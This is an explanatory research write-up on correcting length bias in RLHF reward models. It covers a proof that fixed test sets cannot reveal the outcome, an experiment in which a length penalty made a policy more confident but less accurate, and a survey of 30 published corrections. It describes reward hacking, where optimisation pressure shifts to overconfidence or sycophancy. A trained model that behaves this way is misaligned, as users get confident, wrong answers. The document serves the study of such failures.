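"No effect" means that quality and the other features did not change, so the answers may still have become shorter. Overcorrection can occur either because the correction was too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A weaker correction would help in the first case but does not generally solve the problem in the second.

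The outcome can also depend on the data used to design the correction. A developer who estimates the effect of length from human labels may subtract a different amount than one who uses AI feedback, so the same method could succeed with one dataset and overcorrect with the other.

### Why a fixed test set cannot identify the outcome

Take length and confidence as two spurious features, and suppose that a reward model scores answers by

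$$r=a\cdot\text{length}+b\cdot\text{confidence}+\text{quality}$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. The correction removes the first term. On a fixed test set this looks like a complete success, because the score no longer depends on length and still depends on confidence exactly as before.

What the trained policy will write depends on something else, which is how the features go together in the reference model's own answers. If short answers from that model also tend to sound more confident, then making answers shorter will make them more confident too. With normally distributed features, each measured in standard deviations, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

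$$\Delta\text{confidence}=-\rho_{LC}\,\frac{a}{\beta},\qquad \Delta\text{quality}=-\rho_{LQ}\,\frac{a}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers, and $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality. The original reward pushed the policy towards long answers and towards whatever came with them. Removing the length term takes away both pushes. The table uses $a=\beta=0.1$ and assumes that confidence and quality are uncorrelated:

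| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In all five rows, answers become one standard deviation shorter, and the reward model, correction and test set are the same. Only the reference model differs. Any score computed from the test set must therefore be identical in every row, however many examples the set contains. This applies to ranking accuracy, the correlation between length and reward, and even a comparison with the true quality of each test answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove the general result for success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

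Measuring the two trained policies does distinguish the outcomes, because the categories depend only on the changes in confidence and quality. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, although it follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to choose which features to track.

The impossibility result shows that a good test score can occur with a bad outcome, but not how often this happens. It also relies on test answers that come from somewhere other than the reference model. A developer who tested on the reference model's own answers could estimate the two correlations in the table and, in this simple example, predict the outcome. Real reward models are more complicated, so the developer would still need to check the prediction on a trained policy.

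### Shorter answers, more confidence and less accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. From each reward they subtracted a cost for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\cdot\frac{\text{tokens in }y}{100}$$

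They trained four policies, with different random seeds, at each of three penalties: $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8. The average results changed as follows between no penalty and the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
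| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions, answered freely) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The policies trained without a penalty were about as confident and accurate as the starting model, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning alone, caused the decline. The correction would have looked successful to anyone who checked only answer length and the MMLU score.

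Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to raise the reward moved from length to confidence, a harmful substitution. Confidence rose while accuracy fell in the experiment, but this does not show that the rise caused the fall. The 0.04 rise in confidence is small next to the loss of 15 percentage points in accuracy. Perhaps shorter answers left out steps that had helped the model reach the right fact. The main problem would then be an excessive length penalty, with the extra confidence as a side effect. A run that penalised both length and unjustified confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

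It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. The researchers chose the penalties in advance instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Llama-8B weakly favoured longer answers to general prompts but did worse when correct mathematics answers were verbose. They also found that its scores for chosen and rejected answers in RewardBench 2 differ by about 20 points on average. At $\lambda=8$, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points, or about 40% of that difference. The experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence about a correction that removes only the reward model's own bias.

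The label "harmful" depends on using TriviaQA to measure quality. If the researchers had used MMLU, measured quality would have stayed the same and the substitution would have counted as neutral. TriviaQA is probably the better choice, since users mostly ask questions without giving four options. But the policies were trained on UltraFeedback prompts, so rating their answers to similar prompts would have measured quality more directly.

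### How far the result generalises

The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one training algorithm, so it cannot show how common substitution is. A larger model might keep its accuracy when it writes less, or a different reward model might not favour confident answers. The result is unlikely to be an accident of one run, because each penalty was tested with four seeds, but the extra seeds do not show whether it would hold for other models or algorithms.

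Lamparth and colleagues also looked for connected features in eight other language models. They used 14,375 of the models' answers to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict instead, the link with length was too weak to distinguish from zero.

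These findings suggest that penalising length could make a model more sycophantic. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to a user. The two tests measure different kinds of sycophancy, so they do not contradict each other. But they show that a correlation in existing answers may not reliably predict what a correction will change.

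Tests of the calibration by Huang and colleagues add some breadth because they cover five reward models. With the AllenAI model, the calibration lowered best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics questions from 71.5% to 67.9%, although the pooled correlation with length almost disappeared. The correction failed in this case, but not necessarily because the bias moved to another feature. Nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers, so the calibration could equally have overcorrected for length.

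### A survey of 30 published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to certify a success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. One of those two methods, from *One Bias After Another*, did improve results for four of five reward models. Another 12 works measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not track a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality at the policy level. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence.

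The survey is evidence of missing measurements, not of 30 failures. The 12 works with measured improvements could all be successes. Some may be contaminated successes, which a developer might gladly accept if the answers became much better and only slightly more confident.

The standard is also strict in counting any change in another spurious feature against a correction, even a welcome change. If a length correction also removes unnecessary headings, it is a contaminated success at best under the definitions. Length is correlated with so many other features that hardly any effective length correction could leave them all unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues allow for small changes by using tolerance bands when a study reports its uncertainty, but larger improvements still count against a correction. It would make more sense to count only changes that move a feature further from its intended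 distribution.

The standard is lenient about features that carry some useful information. They do not count as spurious, so a shift towards them is not a substitution. Because detail is often useful, a correction that replaced padding with many marginal details could pass.

### What a practical test would report

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running the corrected reward model in best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Best-of-N takes little compute. Fein and colleagues' test on general prompts needed about 33,000 answers from a 1-billion-parameter model and no policy training. However, best-of-N can only select from answers the reference model already writes, so a short training run is more likely to reveal new behaviors.

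The test should cover at least two reference models from different families, because the same correction can affect each one differently. It should also compare several strengths of correction. If a length penalty of 8 lowers accuracy but a penalty of 2 does not, the penalty of 8 was probably too strong. If accuracy falls at every strength, length probably provided useful information.

Lamparth and colleagues also ask developers to report the overall size of the rewards before and after the correction. Removing a term often shrinks the rewards, which has the same effect as raising $\beta$. Flattery might then decrease only because the policy learned less overall.

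For preference data, the list of features should also include formatting and refusals of harmless requests. Developers should state in advance how large a change in each feature they would accept, and in which direction. They also need a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's biases, such as correctness on questions with known answers or ratings from people who have time to check the facts. Even then, a good result would cover only the features on the list, and the policy could still have changed in ways nobody measured.
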